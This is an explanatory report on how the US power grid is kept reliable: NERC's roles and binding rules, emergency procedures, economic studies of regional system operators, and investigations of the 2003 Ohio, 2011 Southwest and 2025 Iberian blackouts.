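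Whether security is worth that much depends on how often lines fail and how far the damage spreads. Suppose the blackout would last two hours and cost customers $10,000 for each MWh not delivered, for a total of $20 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if a line failed more than once in 1,250 hours, or about seven times a year, and few lines fail that often. If the failure spread and did ten times as much damage, one line failure every 17 months would be enough to justify the precaution.

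Operators applying the N-1 rule do not make this calculation. They enforce the limit whether it costs $16,000 an hour or $160, so the rule must sometimes cost more than it saves. But companies do not have to agree on the probability of a rare disaster before anyone acts, and an inspector can check afterward whether the operator kept to the limit.

A western seller gains from ignoring the limit because its power is worth only $20 per MWh in the west, while customers in the east pay $60. If the owner of an idle western plant could sell another 100 MW to an eastern buyer, they could share up to $4,000 an hour. Everyone in the east would bear the added risk, but the deal would look harmless on most days because no line would fail. The operator therefore needs the authority to refuse the sale.

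The operator also needs to have no financial stake in the sale. If eastern customers pay $60 for every MWh, they pay $60,000 an hour in total, while the plants receive $36,000. American operators distribute the remaining $24,000 to companies that hold financial rights to the lines. An operator that could keep this money would have a reason to leave the lines congested, because a third line would end the price difference and the income from it. An operator that owned western plants could sell more power by setting the limit too high.

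Exceeding some limits could start a failure that spreads across an interconnection. NERC lets a company exceed one of these limits only for a set time of at most 30 minutes. If two companies calculate different limits for the same equipment, NERC requires them to operate to the stricter one.

### Reserves, and who caused the imbalance

Instructions issued every five minutes are too slow when a large plant fails. Within seconds, speed controls on generators throughout the interconnection increase the generators' output and stop the frequency from falling further. Selected plants then respond to automatic signals that arrive every few seconds. After that, the operator calls on contingency reserves, which are plants that have agreed to increase output or customers that have agreed to cut consumption, usually within ten minutes.

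The reserves have to be in the right place. In the two-region grid, a single plant might produce the east's 400 MW. If it fails, extra power from the west replaces it, and each line carries 500 MW. The east still has power and no line is overloaded, but losing a line would black out the east. More western reserves would not help, so the operator has to start 400 MW of eastern reserves to bring imports back to 600 MW.

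On a larger grid, power from many companies rushes in to replace the lost output, so the area responsible has to be identifiable. Operators use a measure called area control error:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + bias × (actual frequency − 60 hertz)

The bias is the amount of help the area should give its neighbors for each hertz of change in frequency. Suppose an area with a bias of 1,000 MW per hertz loses a 120 MW plant. The frequency falls from 60 hertz to 59.98, so the area should give 20 MW of help, but its exports drop from 600 MW to 500. Its error is −100 − 20, or −120 MW, the size of the lost plant. A neighbor with the same bias exports 20 MW more than scheduled. Its error is 20 − 20, or zero, because it has only given the expected help.

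Each area can calculate its own area control error from meters at its borders, without knowing what happened inside any other area. When an area loses a large amount of power supply, NERC gives it 15 minutes to correct the error, so its neighbors do not have to support it indefinitely.

### Who can give orders

NERC's *Functional Model V5.1* (2019) separates the control-room work into several roles. Three of them involve giving orders to other companies:

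| Role | Job | Who must obey its orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Balancing authority** | Matches supply, demand and trade with other areas, and supports the frequency | Transmission operators, generator operators, local distribution companies |
| **Transmission operator** | Keeps lines and voltages within limits in its area | Balancing authorities, generator operators, local distribution companies |
| **Reliability coordinator** | Watches a wide region and acts when its reliability is at risk | All of the above, including balancing authorities and transmission operators |

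One organization can hold more than one role, and PJM holds all three. Outside the organized markets, a utility often acts as its own balancing authority and transmission operator but answers to a reliability coordinator run by another organization. Since 2019 the California operator has been the reliability coordinator for many western utilities outside its main market. A company can therefore accept a coordinator's safety orders without joining its market.

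A balancing authority and a transmission operator can give each other orders, so they might disagree. The reliability coordinator can settle the matter because it holds the highest level of authority for reliable operation, according to the *Bulk Power Systems Reliability Primer* from NLR, a federal energy laboratory. If two coordinators disagree about whether an emergency exists, NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* tells them to carry out the plan of the one that identified it. This rule will sometimes cause an unnecessary response, but it lets them act before they resolve the disagreement.

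NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2017) allows a company to refuse a coordinator's order only if it is physically unable to comply or if complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or legal requirements, so it cannot refuse just because it would lose money. A company that cannot comply must tell the coordinator. It must also keep voice recordings for 90 days and other records for 12 months, so that an auditor can reconstruct who ordered what.

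These orders are binding in normal conditions as well as emergencies. An earlier version of the standard used a narrower term, "reliability directive". NERC replaced it with "operating instruction" after FERC argued that switching a line on a quiet day could matter too. If the coordinator had to prove there was an emergency before anyone obeyed, companies could use up the available time arguing about it.

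### From a warning to load shedding

Operators prepare for shortages with a fixed sequence of steps, starting with the least disruptive. Entergy's *MISO Operating Procedures* (2022), from a utility in the southern part of the Midwest operator's territory, summarizes the operator's version:

1. **Warning.** MISO expects that it may soon fall short of its required reserves. It cuts exports that it has the right to interrupt and schedules all the outside supply it can get.
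2. **Step 1, Energy Emergency Alert 1.** All available resources are in use. MISO tells generators to start any plants that are still off, but leaves its reserves untouched.
3. **Steps 2 to 4, Alert 2.** To keep ordinary customers connected, MISO calls on customers who have agreed to cut their consumption, uses its contingency reserves and buys emergency power from neighbors. Utilities ask the public to use less and prepare to disconnect customers.
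4. **Step 5, Alert 3.** MISO orders load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid.

The balancing authority gives most of these orders because it is responsible for matching supply and demand. The reliability coordinator declares the alert level, so neighboring areas also know how serious the shortage is. MISO holds both roles, but elsewhere the balancing authority may have to ask a separate coordinator to declare the alert.

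When load shedding begins, MISO decides how many megawatts to cut, and the local utilities choose the circuits and open the switches. They try to spare hospitals and similar customers and often rotate the cuts among neighborhoods.

In the two-region grid, one of the lines might fail on a day when the eastern plants can produce only 300 MW. The remaining line can bring in 600 MW, so the region has 900 MW for customers who want 1,000. If nobody cuts demand, the line overloads and disconnects, and all the customers could lose power. Cutting 100 MW of demand keeps the other 900 MW supplied. As with other precautions, each utility would rather its neighbors made the cuts. A common operator can spread them in proportion to each utility's demand.

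When a line is overloaded, there may be no time for public appeals or purchases. The transmission operator or the reliability coordinator can then order plants to change their output, or cut off customers directly. It can also ask neighboring transmission operators for help, which they must give if they can. Under NERC's rule, the company asking must already have taken comparable emergency steps, so a utility cannot rely on its neighbors just to spare its own customers.

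As a last defense, relays automatically disconnect blocks of customers if the grid's frequency falls far below its usual range, typically to around 59.5 hertz. The National Academies' *The Electric Power System Today* gives the usual range as 59.98 to 60.02 hertz.

### How the duties became binding

Until 2007 much of this depended on cooperation. Two expert groups recommended mandatory rules in 1997, and NERC then negotiated draft legislation with the industry and the Department of Energy. NERC's board approved the text in February 1999, but Congress did not pass it. The blackout of August 2003 created political pressure to pass it, and Congress enacted the text almost verbatim in the Energy Policy Act of August 8, 2005, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (2025) by First and Faugust, two FERC lawyers writing in a personal capacity.

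The law added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under this section, FERC certifies one "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards for everyone who uses, owns or operates the high-voltage grid. The organization must be independent, represent the industry fairly and offer due process. FERC certified NERC in July 2006.

NERC had modeled itself on the securities industry, in which exchanges and dealers' associations enforced rules on their own members under a government agency's supervision. Lawyers call such a body a self-regulatory organization. This arrangement uses engineers who know the equipment, but it also gives regulated companies a large part in writing their own rules. Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that the case for it has weakened since competition came to the electricity industry.

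FERC can approve a standard that NERC proposes, remand it (send it back for more work), or direct NERC to develop or change a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. On March 16, 2007, FERC approved 83 of the first 107 standards NERC had filed and ordered changes to some of them. In *Order No. 713-A* (2009), it accepted NERC's revised standard on the procedure for cancelling trades that overload the lines, so the new version could take effect, and told NERC to fix specific problems afterward.

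NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional organizations, which conduct audits and spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. First and Faugust count about 1,200 to 1,400 registered companies for most of the period, and more than 1,800 after a recent drive to register wind and solar plants. Each company registers for the roles it performs, and each standard lists the roles it covers. A small company can still fall under the rules if NERC reasonably considers it important to grid reliability.

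As of August 2026, the maximum civil penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations. FERC set that figure in January 2025. It would normally have risen with inflation in 2026, but there was no cost-of-living adjustment that year, according to another agency's notice in the Federal Register (2026).

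In the two-region grid, ignoring the import limit saves $384,000 a day, so the maximum fine is about four times the gain. That would deter a company that thought it had at least a one-in-four chance of paying it, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. A fine is also small compared with the roughly $10 billion in losses that First and Faugust cite for the 2003 blackout. Regulators could never recover such losses afterward, so they use penalties mainly to make neglect expensive before it causes damage. Fines work poorly on a non-profit system operator, which has to get the money from its members or customers.

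A company can follow every standard and still have a blackout. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2020) cautions that Congress did not "outlaw" blackouts when it passed section 215, and that nobody can guarantee they won't happen.

### Reports, alerts and shared warnings

NERC also needs to learn about failures that its standards did not anticipate. One standard requires companies to report certain events, such as an outage affecting many customers or a control center that can no longer monitor the grid. FERC says the standard is meant to give accurate reports to NERC's event analysis group, which studies how each event affected the wider grid. Companies then take part in a more detailed, mostly voluntary analysis. NERC publishes useful findings as "lessons learned" without naming the company, so that others can check their own equipment for the same fault.

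When a problem needs quicker attention, NERC can send the industry an alert at one of three levels. A Level 1 alert only gives advice. At Level 2, NERC recommends specific actions, and at Level 3 it calls them essential. Companies must report what they have done in response to Level 2 and Level 3 alerts. An alert lacks the legal force of a standard, but NERC can issue one much faster, and the replies show how many companies have the problem. ReliabilityFirst, one of the six regional enforcement bodies, included a reminder about a new Level 3 alert in its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026).

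NERC runs a separate Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center for cyberattacks and physical threats. Companies send it reports of suspicious activity, and it passes warnings to the rest of the industry, often without identifying the source. Companies must report some cyberattacks on important control systems within one hour of determining that the incident qualifies.

Companies share much of the other information voluntarily, and they have a reason to withhold it because NERC can also penalize them. NERC therefore keeps its enforcement staff separate from the center, so a utility can describe a suspicious login to the center without giving evidence to its auditor.

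## Statistical studies of regions that joined a system operator

If a system operator restores the coordination that separate companies lack, areas that join one should use their existing power plants more cheaply than areas that stay out. *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) tests this on nearly the whole American grid. It compares the 60 control areas that joined an operator on one of 15 dates between 1999 and 2012 with the 38 that stayed out. The data include each area's hourly demand, the output of its generating units and the cost of running them. They contain more than 530 million observations and cover about $1 trillion of fuel.

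### Measuring the cost of an area that trades

A utility's fuel bill is a poor measure of how well it uses its plants. If it shuts down a plant and buys the power from a neighbor, its bill falls by the full cost of that plant's output, while the neighbor's bill rises. Nobody can trace which generator served which customer, so Cicala split costs into two quantities that he could calculate from each area's data.

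Out-of-merit cost is the difference between what an area spent on generation and what the same output would have cost from its cheapest plants. Suppose an area has three plants of 100 MW each, which cost $20, $40 and $70 per megawatt-hour to run, and its customers want 250 MW. The $40 plant is down for repairs, so the utility runs the other two and imports 50 MW. It spends $9,000 an hour to generate 200 MW. The cheapest 200 MW would have cost $6,000 an hour, so its out-of-merit cost is $3,000 an hour.

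The other quantity is the gain from trade:

gain from trade = cheapest cost of meeting local demand − cheapest cost of what the area generates + marginal cost × (generation − demand)

The marginal cost here is $40, the running cost of the last of the cheapest 200 megawatts. The gain in the example is $9,500 − $6,000 − ($40 × 50) = $1,500. The area avoided producing 50 MW at $70 per megawatt, and the formula values the imports that replaced it at $40 per megawatt. The same formula gives an exporter's gain.

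Some out-of-merit cost is unavoidable, and an owner who keeps a cheap plant offline to raise prices produces the same pattern in the data. Cicala therefore drew his conclusions from changes in these costs rather than their level.

Cicala measured the changes using difference-in-differences. Suppose out-of-merit cost falls by 20% in an area that joins an operator and by 5% over the same period in areas that do not, perhaps because gas became cheaper. The estimated effect of joining is then a reduction of 15 percentage points. He compared areas hour by hour, adjusted for each area's demand and the lowest possible cost of meeting it, and averaged the effect over the first two years after an area joined.

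### What changed when areas joined

Areas that joined an operator traded about 25% more electricity with other areas, their gains from trade rose by 55%, and their out-of-merit costs fell by 16%. Together these changes cut production costs by about 5%, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. If Cicala had counted only fuel bills and treated imports as free, he would have reported a saving of 8%.

Cicala's 2017 working paper had quite different numbers. In it, he used machine learning to predict which plants would have run if the areas had not joined, and compared the prediction with the plants that did run.

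| Effect of joining an operator | 2017 working paper | 2022 article |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity traded between areas | +10% | +25% |
| Gains from trade | +20% | +55% |
| Output from out-of-merit plants | −10% | −5% |
| Out-of-merit cost | −20% | −16% |
| Total saving | $3 billion a year | $3–5 billion a year, about 5% |

Every effect kept the same direction under the new method, and the total saving stayed in the same range. The split between more trade and better use of local plants changed, so the 55% figure is less reliable than the 5% figure. The two versions also use much the same data, so they are not independent confirmations.

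Cicala calculates his margins of error by treating each area in each month as an independent observation. He notes that readers who count only 98 independent observations, one per area, should roughly double those margins. The changes in trade, gains from trade and out-of-merit cost would still be statistically significant, but the 5% drop in the use of out-of-merit plants would be borderline.

The effects also differed widely between operators. PJM and MISO, the Midwest operator, both combined many control areas and had effects fairly close to the average. The Southwest Power Pool, which at first ran a real-time market without day-ahead scheduling, generally had smaller effects. In Texas, out-of-merit cost did not clearly fall, and the use of out-of-merit plants rose by 9%.

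New York and New England were each a single control area before and after the change, and their results conflict on whether extra trade comes from putting several areas under one operator. New York, which already had a tight pool, had no measurable increase in trade with other areas, which fits that explanation, though its out-of-merit costs fell by about 30%. New England's trade more than doubled, but Cicala warns that other events there at the time could explain the increase, and that all the comparisons between operators are exploratory.

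Joining had its largest effects in mild months, when owners take plants down for maintenance. Cicala interprets this to mean that utilities used to replace an offline plant's output with power from their own expensive units, and that an operator's market let cheaper plants elsewhere supply it instead. He told the American Economic Association that the results highlight the value of "integrating these separate utilities in a common marketplace" as well as the value of markets.

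His estimates apply to the areas that joined, and areas that stayed out might have gained less. The estimates also treat the existing plants and lines as fixed, so they cannot show whether operators get the right new ones built.

### PJM's expansion in October 2004

*Market Organization and Efficiency in Electricity Markets* (Mansur and White, 2008) examines one of the 15 dates more closely. On one day in October 2004, 19 Midwestern firms joined PJM. Seven were subsidiaries of American Electric Power, one of the biggest traders in the region. Until then, all 19 had traded only through two-party contracts. They joined because of a merger settlement with federal authorities about five years earlier, so the date probably did not depend on whether they expected trading to improve.

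The same companies owned the same plants and used the same lines before and after the switch, and only the trading rules changed. Firms could still make two-party deals outside PJM. If the newcomers traded more after joining, it was probably because PJM's auction let them complete trades they could not arrange before. A smaller price gap between the Midwest and PJM would also support this explanation. From these changes and data on plants' costs, Mansur and White concluded that the expansion substantially improved efficiency and that the gains far exceeded the cost of the switch.

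They also explain why two-party trading had failed to capture such large gains. Under the old system, traders submitted each deal to an administrator, who accepted it if the lines had room after earlier bookings. Suppose a line has room for 80 units of power. One pair of traders books a deal for 80 units, worth $2 per unit, and 75% of that power, or 60 units, crosses the line. Another pair then proposes a deal for 1,200 units, worth $10 per unit, of which only 5%, also 60 units, would cross the line. The line has room for only 20 more units, so the second pair can trade no more than 400.

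The two deals are worth $4,160 in total. Cutting the first to about 27 units would have made room for all of the second and raised the total to $12,053. The second pair could pay the first to reduce its deal, if it knew whom to pay. Traders told Mansur and White that they hesitated even over arrangements they could identify, because prices might change between signing one contract and the next. An auction that processes all the offers at once avoids both problems.

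In a study of one event, an apparent effect of joining may come from some other change in the Midwest that autumn. Cicala's results make this less likely, because he compared PJM's new members with areas elsewhere in the same hours and also found more trade and lower costs.

### Estimates of what separation costs

Another group of economists has asked what happens to costs when a utility no longer owns both plants and wires. John Kwoka and Roland Meyer studied American utilities, and Klaus Gugler and co-authors studied European ones. In this kind of study the researchers estimate how a company's total cost depends on how much power it generates and how much it delivers. They then calculate:

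cost of separation = (cost of a generator alone + cost of a network company alone − cost of one company doing both) / cost of one company doing both

If an integrated utility spends $1,000 million a year on work that would cost two specialized companies $650 million and $450 million, separation raises costs by 10%. Kwoka, Meyer, and Gugler's group all concluded that integrated companies save money, which appears to contradict Cicala.

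Both results can be true, because Cicala measured the effect of joining an operator, while the other studies compare one company with two inside the same area. Suppose the integrated utility in the example spends $400 million of its $1,000 million on running its plants, and joining an operator saves 5% of that, or $20 million:

| Annual cost, in millions | Outside an operator's market | Inside one |
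|---|---|---|
| **One integrated company** | $1,000 | $980 |
| **Separate generator and network company** | $1,100 | $1,080 |

In the table, joining an operator lowers costs and separating firms raises them, each regardless of the other. A region that does both, as some American states did, could end up paying more even though its operator works well. The many areas that joined an operator but kept their traditional regulation could get the saving without the cost of a breakup. Plant sales are unlikely to explain Cicala's results, because the growth of independent ownership did not coincide with when areas joined.

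The table assumes that the two effects add up, but they may not. Part of the cost of separation comes from losing coordination between plants and lines, and an operator supplies that coordination. Separation might therefore cost, for example, $100 million outside an operator's market but only $60 million inside one. An estimate from a region without an operator would then overstate the cost in a region that has one.

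Separation can also have benefits. Cicala cites studies of restructuring which found that plants spent 5–10% less time on maintenance and cut their labor and fuel costs by 5–15%, but did not get noticeably better at turning heat into electricity. These studies mostly follow plants through a change of regulation or ownership. That is a stronger design than comparing always-integrated companies with never-integrated ones, which may also differ in age, territory or customers in ways that can distort the estimated effect of integration. But a study of plants would miss any extra cost that separation imposes on the network. Theory and evidence both make it plausible that separation has some cost, but the size of that cost is much less certain than the saving from common dispatch.

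### What operators say they are worth

System operators publish their own estimates, which are usually larger. MISO calls its annual version the Value Proposition. For 2024 it claimed benefits of more than $5 billion, or $15 for every dollar its members spent on membership, according to Great River Energy's *MISO’s value proposition exceeds $5 billion in 2024*, a summary by one of those members. The main components were:

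- $2.9 billion to $3.9 billion from sharing generating capacity;
- $881 million to $974 million from cheaper dispatch and reserves;
- $403 million to $474 million from placing wind and solar plants in better locations.

Only the dispatch component resembles what Cicala measured. Its size is plausible for one large operator if all operators together save $3 billion to $5 billion. The capacity component is more than half of the total and depends heavily on what MISO assumes its members would do without it. RTO Insider, a trade publication, describes the comparison as one between membership and "going it alone".

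Suppose two utilities each have a peak demand of 1,000 MW, but at different hours, so their combined peak is 1,800 MW. If capacity must exceed peak demand by 15%, they need 2,300 MW separately and 2,070 MW together. At $100,000 a year per megawatt of capacity, sharing saves $23 million a year. But utilities were sharing reserves in voluntary pools decades before system operators existed. If these two would have saved half of that through a pool anyway, the system operator accounts for only the other $11.5 million.

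*Southern Value of Strengthening Competition on the Midcontinent Grid*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors competitive markets, reviews an earlier edition in which MISO estimated that sharing let its members do without 16,000 to 22,000 MW of plants. R Street objects that MISO treats its territory as uniform, although only a narrow connection joins its southern part to the rest. Southern utilities cannot count on northern plants as much as a single total implies.

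The same problem arises when a member estimates its own share of the benefits. Ameren Missouri, a utility in MISO, told its state regulator that its part of a $3.6 billion benefit was roughly $250 million a year. It multiplied the total by its share of MISO's demand, which is reasonable only if the benefits are spread in proportion to demand.

R Street also notes that MISO counts its own administrative costs but leaves out what utilities and state regulators spend on lawyers, engineers and meetings. R Street estimates these costs at perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with MISO's budget of hundreds of millions. Adding $50 million would lower the 2024 benefit-cost ratio from 15 to about 13. The choice of counterfactual affects the ratio far more, and R Street still considers the benefits much larger than the costs.

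The California operator makes similar claims for a more limited arrangement, a real-time market in which western utilities trade while keeping their own control areas. California ISO's *Western Energy Imbalance Market Surpasses $8 Billion in Total Benefits Since Inception* (2026) puts the benefits at $1.62 billion for 2025. As with MISO, the operator calculated the benefits itself and has an interest in attracting and keeping members. Such claims show where an operator thinks its value lies, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison with areas that did not join.

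### Why lower cost is not evidence of higher reliability

Cicala, like Mansur and White, measured the cost of producing electricity, and their results would look much the same whether blackouts had become rarer or more common. An operator can also cut costs by taking more risk. In the two-region grid used earlier to explain the N-1 rule, a researcher with data only on fuel and output would have recorded a 44% saving if the operator had stopped following the rule. The increase in trade does not show that reliability improved either, because more trade can mean that lines run closer to their limits. Blumsack, Apt and Lave argue in a Carnegie Mellon working paper that the American transmission system was not designed for the volume of long-distance trade that regional markets create.

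The cost studies contain no evidence that the savings came from added risk. An operator that sees the whole region can find spare capacity on a line and can also spot an overload that two utilities would each have missed, so cost and reliability could improve together. Researchers would need data on outages or violations of operating limits to tell which happened.

According to R Street, MISO values reliability by estimating how much membership reduces outages and multiplying that reduction by about $10,000 for each megawatt-hour that customers would have lost. The reduction itself is in dispute, and putting a dollar value on it does not make it more certain.

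Measuring that reduction directly is difficult. Most interruptions start on local distribution lines, which system operators do not run, so statistics on hours without power are a poor measure of their effect. Failures of the high-voltage grid are more relevant but much rarer. Suppose ten regions each have a major blackout once in 20 years on average. Over ten years, the expected total would be five. If operators halved the risk, it would be 2.5. But even if operators made no difference, there would be about a one in eight chance of two or fewer blackouts.

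Another problem is that an operator can also protect companies in the comparison group, since a large failure can spread from a member's territory to that of a neighbor that never joined. If blackouts fell equally in both groups, difference-in-differences would show no effect. Cicala found that such spillovers were small for costs, but they could be large for blackouts.

Researchers could count warning signs, such as overloaded lines or emergency alerts, which are far more frequent than blackouts. However, an operator with better monitoring will detect overloads that the utilities missed, so the count could rise even if the grid became safer. A fair comparison would have to apply the same detection method to data from before and after the region joined the operator.

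## Investigations of blackouts and winter storms

Major blackouts are too rare for statistical comparison, but each one leaves a detailed record. Control rooms tape their phone calls, and equipment logs when each line disconnects. Investigators combine these records to establish what each company knew, minute by minute, and what it could have done. The large failures since 2003 have affected areas run by integrated utilities, areas run by system operators, and the borders between them, so the investigations also allow some rough comparisons.

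### Ohio on August 14, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, cut power to about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. It began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy owned both power plants and lines and ran its own control area. FirstEnergy shared transmission lines with its southern neighbor, American Electric Power (AEP). The two companies had different reliability coordinators, MISO for FirstEnergy and PJM for AEP.

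According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, FirstEnergy's grid still met the N-1 rule just before 3:05 p.m., and its staff considered it a fairly normal summer afternoon. But by then, MISO and FirstEnergy had both lost the use of software that should have warned them of trouble.

MISO's problem came first. At about 12:15 its state estimator, the program that works out the condition of the grid from meter readings, gave an unusable result because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 1:00. While working on the problem he had switched off the automatic runs, which normally happened every five minutes, and he forgot to switch them back on before he went to lunch.

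At about 2:40, MISO's staff noticed that the program's automatic runs had stopped and restarted them, but the program failed again. Another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree at 2:02 and disconnected. It belonged to a utility in PJM's area, and MISO had no automatic feed of its status. A MISO engineer suspected this line, but an operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service. MISO did not call PJM to check until about 3:30. The loss of Stuart–Atlanta had almost no effect on the flow of power in FirstEnergy's area, but it kept MISO from seeing that area properly until 4:04, two minutes before the failure began to spread out of control.

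FirstEnergy's own trouble started at 1:31, when a 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shut down and the company had to import more power. Its staff did not check whether the grid could withstand another loss. Shortly after 2:14 the control room's alarm software stalled. The screens still showed most of the data, but no alarms sounded, and the system had no separate way to warn staff that the alarms had stopped.

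The two servers running the software failed at 2:41 and 2:54, and each automatically paged the company's computer staff. The staff restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had solved the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

Four high-voltage lines then failed within an hour:

| Time | Line | Loading when it failed | Who noticed |
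|---|---|---|---|
| **3:05** | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% of its limit | Nobody. MISO received a signal from a switch, but its software did not connect the signal to a line. |
| **3:32** | Hanna–Juniper | 88% of its limit | MISO saw an overload and called FirstEnergy at 3:36, not yet aware that this line was out. |
| **3:41** | Star–South Canton | 93% of its emergency limit | AEP and PJM, whose staff were discussing how to relieve it. |
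| **4:06** | Sammis–Star | Above 120% of its limit | PJM had warned FirstEnergy of the overload at 3:56. |

The first three lines were within their emergency limits and failed because they touched trees that had grown too tall. A tree-trimming crew saw the second contact but reported the wrong line. As each line disconnected, its power shifted to the others and to the smaller lines around Akron, which began to sag and fail as well.

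Other companies kept calling FirstEnergy. AEP called at 2:32 to report that Star–South Canton had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and did not follow up. An operator at the Perry nuclear plant called three times about unstable voltage and warned that the plant was close to shutting down. At 3:42 a FirstEnergy operator finally told the computer staff that his screens had stopped updating. When PJM called about Sammis–Star at 3:56, FirstEnergy's staff still thought the trouble was in AEP's territory.

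AEP and PJM could see part of the problem but had no effective remedy. At 3:35 AEP asked PJM to prepare to cancel 350 MW of trades that were loading the Star–South Canton line. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so staff wanted to know the reason before they acted. The line failed a few minutes later. Cancelling the trades would have made little difference, because most of the power on the line was going to FirstEnergy's own customers.

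The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed. That is about 2% of the 61,800 MW of demand in the area the blackout affected. The task force was less sure how late FirstEnergy could have acted, and thought 3:46 might already have been too late. The company had no automatic scheme for such a cut and did not attempt a manual one. After Sammis–Star disconnected, lines and power plants shut down across the Northeast, and within about six minutes the region had split into isolated pieces.

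### What the utility, the coordinators and the rules contributed

FirstEnergy contributed the most to the blackout. NERC identified seven violations of its policies, four of them by FirstEnergy alone. The company had let trees grow into the space below its lines, had no backup for its alarms, and did not routinely analyze how the next equipment failure would affect the grid. Its operators had never practiced for an emergency on a simulator. They worked on opposite sides of a hallway and kept separate handwritten logs, so they rarely shared the clues they got from phone calls.

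A well-run utility could have avoided these mistakes without an outside coordinator. FirstEnergy had both plants and wires, so the mistakes did not come from separating the two. The task force did not list restructuring among its four groups of causes, but it did recommend an independent study of how restructuring and competition affect reliability.

The coordinators should have caught what FirstEnergy missed. MISO committed two of the other violations, one of which was using outdated readings in a tool meant to monitor key lines in real time. MISO and PJM shared the last violation, which was that they had no joint procedure for when one of them saw a dangerous overload in the other's area. When PJM called MISO at 3:48 about the loss of Star–South Canton, their figures for the flow on Sammis–Star did not match, and they wondered whether the lost line had come back into service.

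The shape of the two territories made this harder. In New York, one operator was both the control area and the reliability coordinator. MISO coordinated 37 control areas and PJM nine, and control areas under one met control areas under the other in 18 places. FERC had asked NERC in advance whether this arrangement could work. NERC provisionally said it could and audited both coordinators in late 2002, but the coordinators had not finished acting on the auditors' recommendations when the investigators wrote their report.

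MISO also had weak authority over FirstEnergy, which had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The agreement would have given MISO clearer power to direct it. The task force thought MISO should still have ordered FirstEnergy to make its grid safe. But MISO did not learn until that evening that the Harding–Chamberlin line had failed, and stronger legal powers would not have helped much while its staff did not know which lines were in service.

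MISO was still a young organization and considered its state estimator to be under development. The task force recommended that FERC approve no new system operators until they met minimum functional requirements. In any industry that sets up a coordinator, companies and regulators may start to rely on it before it can do the job.

The voluntary rules also contributed, though less obviously. NERC had no standard for trees near transmission lines. FirstEnergy trimmed its trees every five years, and a consultant's study for the investigation found that its practices were within the industry norm but that the norm itself was inadequate. Peer pressure, NERC's main tool at the time, is unlikely to correct a company that behaves like its peers. NERC also could not make a company fix problems found in an audit, and FirstEnergy's regional council had never independently checked the company's voltage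 limits.

Congress made the standards mandatory in 2005, as the task force had urged. That alone would not have been enough, because some of the rules FirstEnergy needed to follow did not exist or were too vague to enforce. NERC and its members had known that some were too vague and had been slow to fix them.

Even a clear rule might have left too little time. NERC gave a utility up to 30 minutes to make its grid N-1 secure again after losing a line, and Hanna–Juniper failed 26 minutes after Harding–Chamberlin. The N-1 rule works best when failures are independent, but here the same neglect had put several lines at risk at once.

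The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. An operator who cuts off 1,500 MW of load and prevents a blackout will face thousands of angry customers and may be unable to prove that the blackout would otherwise have happened.

### The Southwest in 2011

Four years after NERC's rules became binding, another failure spread across company borders. On September 8, 2011, a single 500-kilovolt line disconnected during maintenance work. *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout* (Mirheydar, 2012), a presentation by a FERC engineer, describes how the line's power shifted onto smaller lines and overloaded them. Within 11 minutes, 2.7 million customers in Arizona, Southern California and Baja California had lost power, some for up to 12 hours. The N-1 rule is meant to prevent the loss of one line from causing such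 a blackout.

*FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (Troutman Energy Report, 2012), a law firm's summary, lists the official findings. Companies had prepared for the day with outdated models of their neighbors' networks, and during the day they could not see enough of what was happening outside their own. They had also underestimated the effect of smaller lines (below 100 kilovolts) on the main grid and had not studied how their automatic protection schemes would interact.

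The problem of poor visibility across borders had therefore persisted for eight years, despite a change in the law. Troutman's list doesn't include untrimmed trees or alarms that failed to sound, which may mean that companies had learned the more specific lessons from Ohio. Auditors can easily check whether a utility trims its trees, but it is harder to check whether it understands a neighbor's grid well enough, and the neighbor has to supply much of the information.

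This blackout affected both part of the California operator's territory and Arizona utilities that ran their own control rooms, so it does not favor either way of organizing the industry. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* reports that the investigators made 27 recommendations. WECC, the regional body that oversaw reliability in the West, was among the organizations they criticized. The coordinator's job in the West later moved to a separate organization.

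### Spain and Portugal, where the operators own the wires

System operators in Europe usually own their transmission lines, the arrangement Joskow prefers. In Spain, Red Eléctrica owns and runs the high-voltage grid, while other companies own the power plants. TSCNET, one of Europe's regional coordination centers, reports in *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* that Spain and Portugal lost power completely that day and a small area of southwestern France had brief disturbances. The official investigators called it the most serious event on the European grid in more than two decades, according to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*.

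ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report in March 2026. A panel of 49 people from grid operators, coordination centers and regulators wrote it, with chairs from two operators that the blackout had not affected. They found a combination of causes:

- oscillations, in which power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid;
- gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power;
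- differences in how voltage was regulated;
- plants in Spain that rapidly reduced their output or disconnected;
- uneven ability to stabilize the grid.

Voltage problems can spread from one plant to another. If the voltage rises too far, automatic protection disconnects a plant to prevent damage. If that plant was absorbing reactive power, its disconnection pushes the voltage higher for the plants that remain. The operator can adjust its own equipment, but it also needs help from generators, which belong to other companies.

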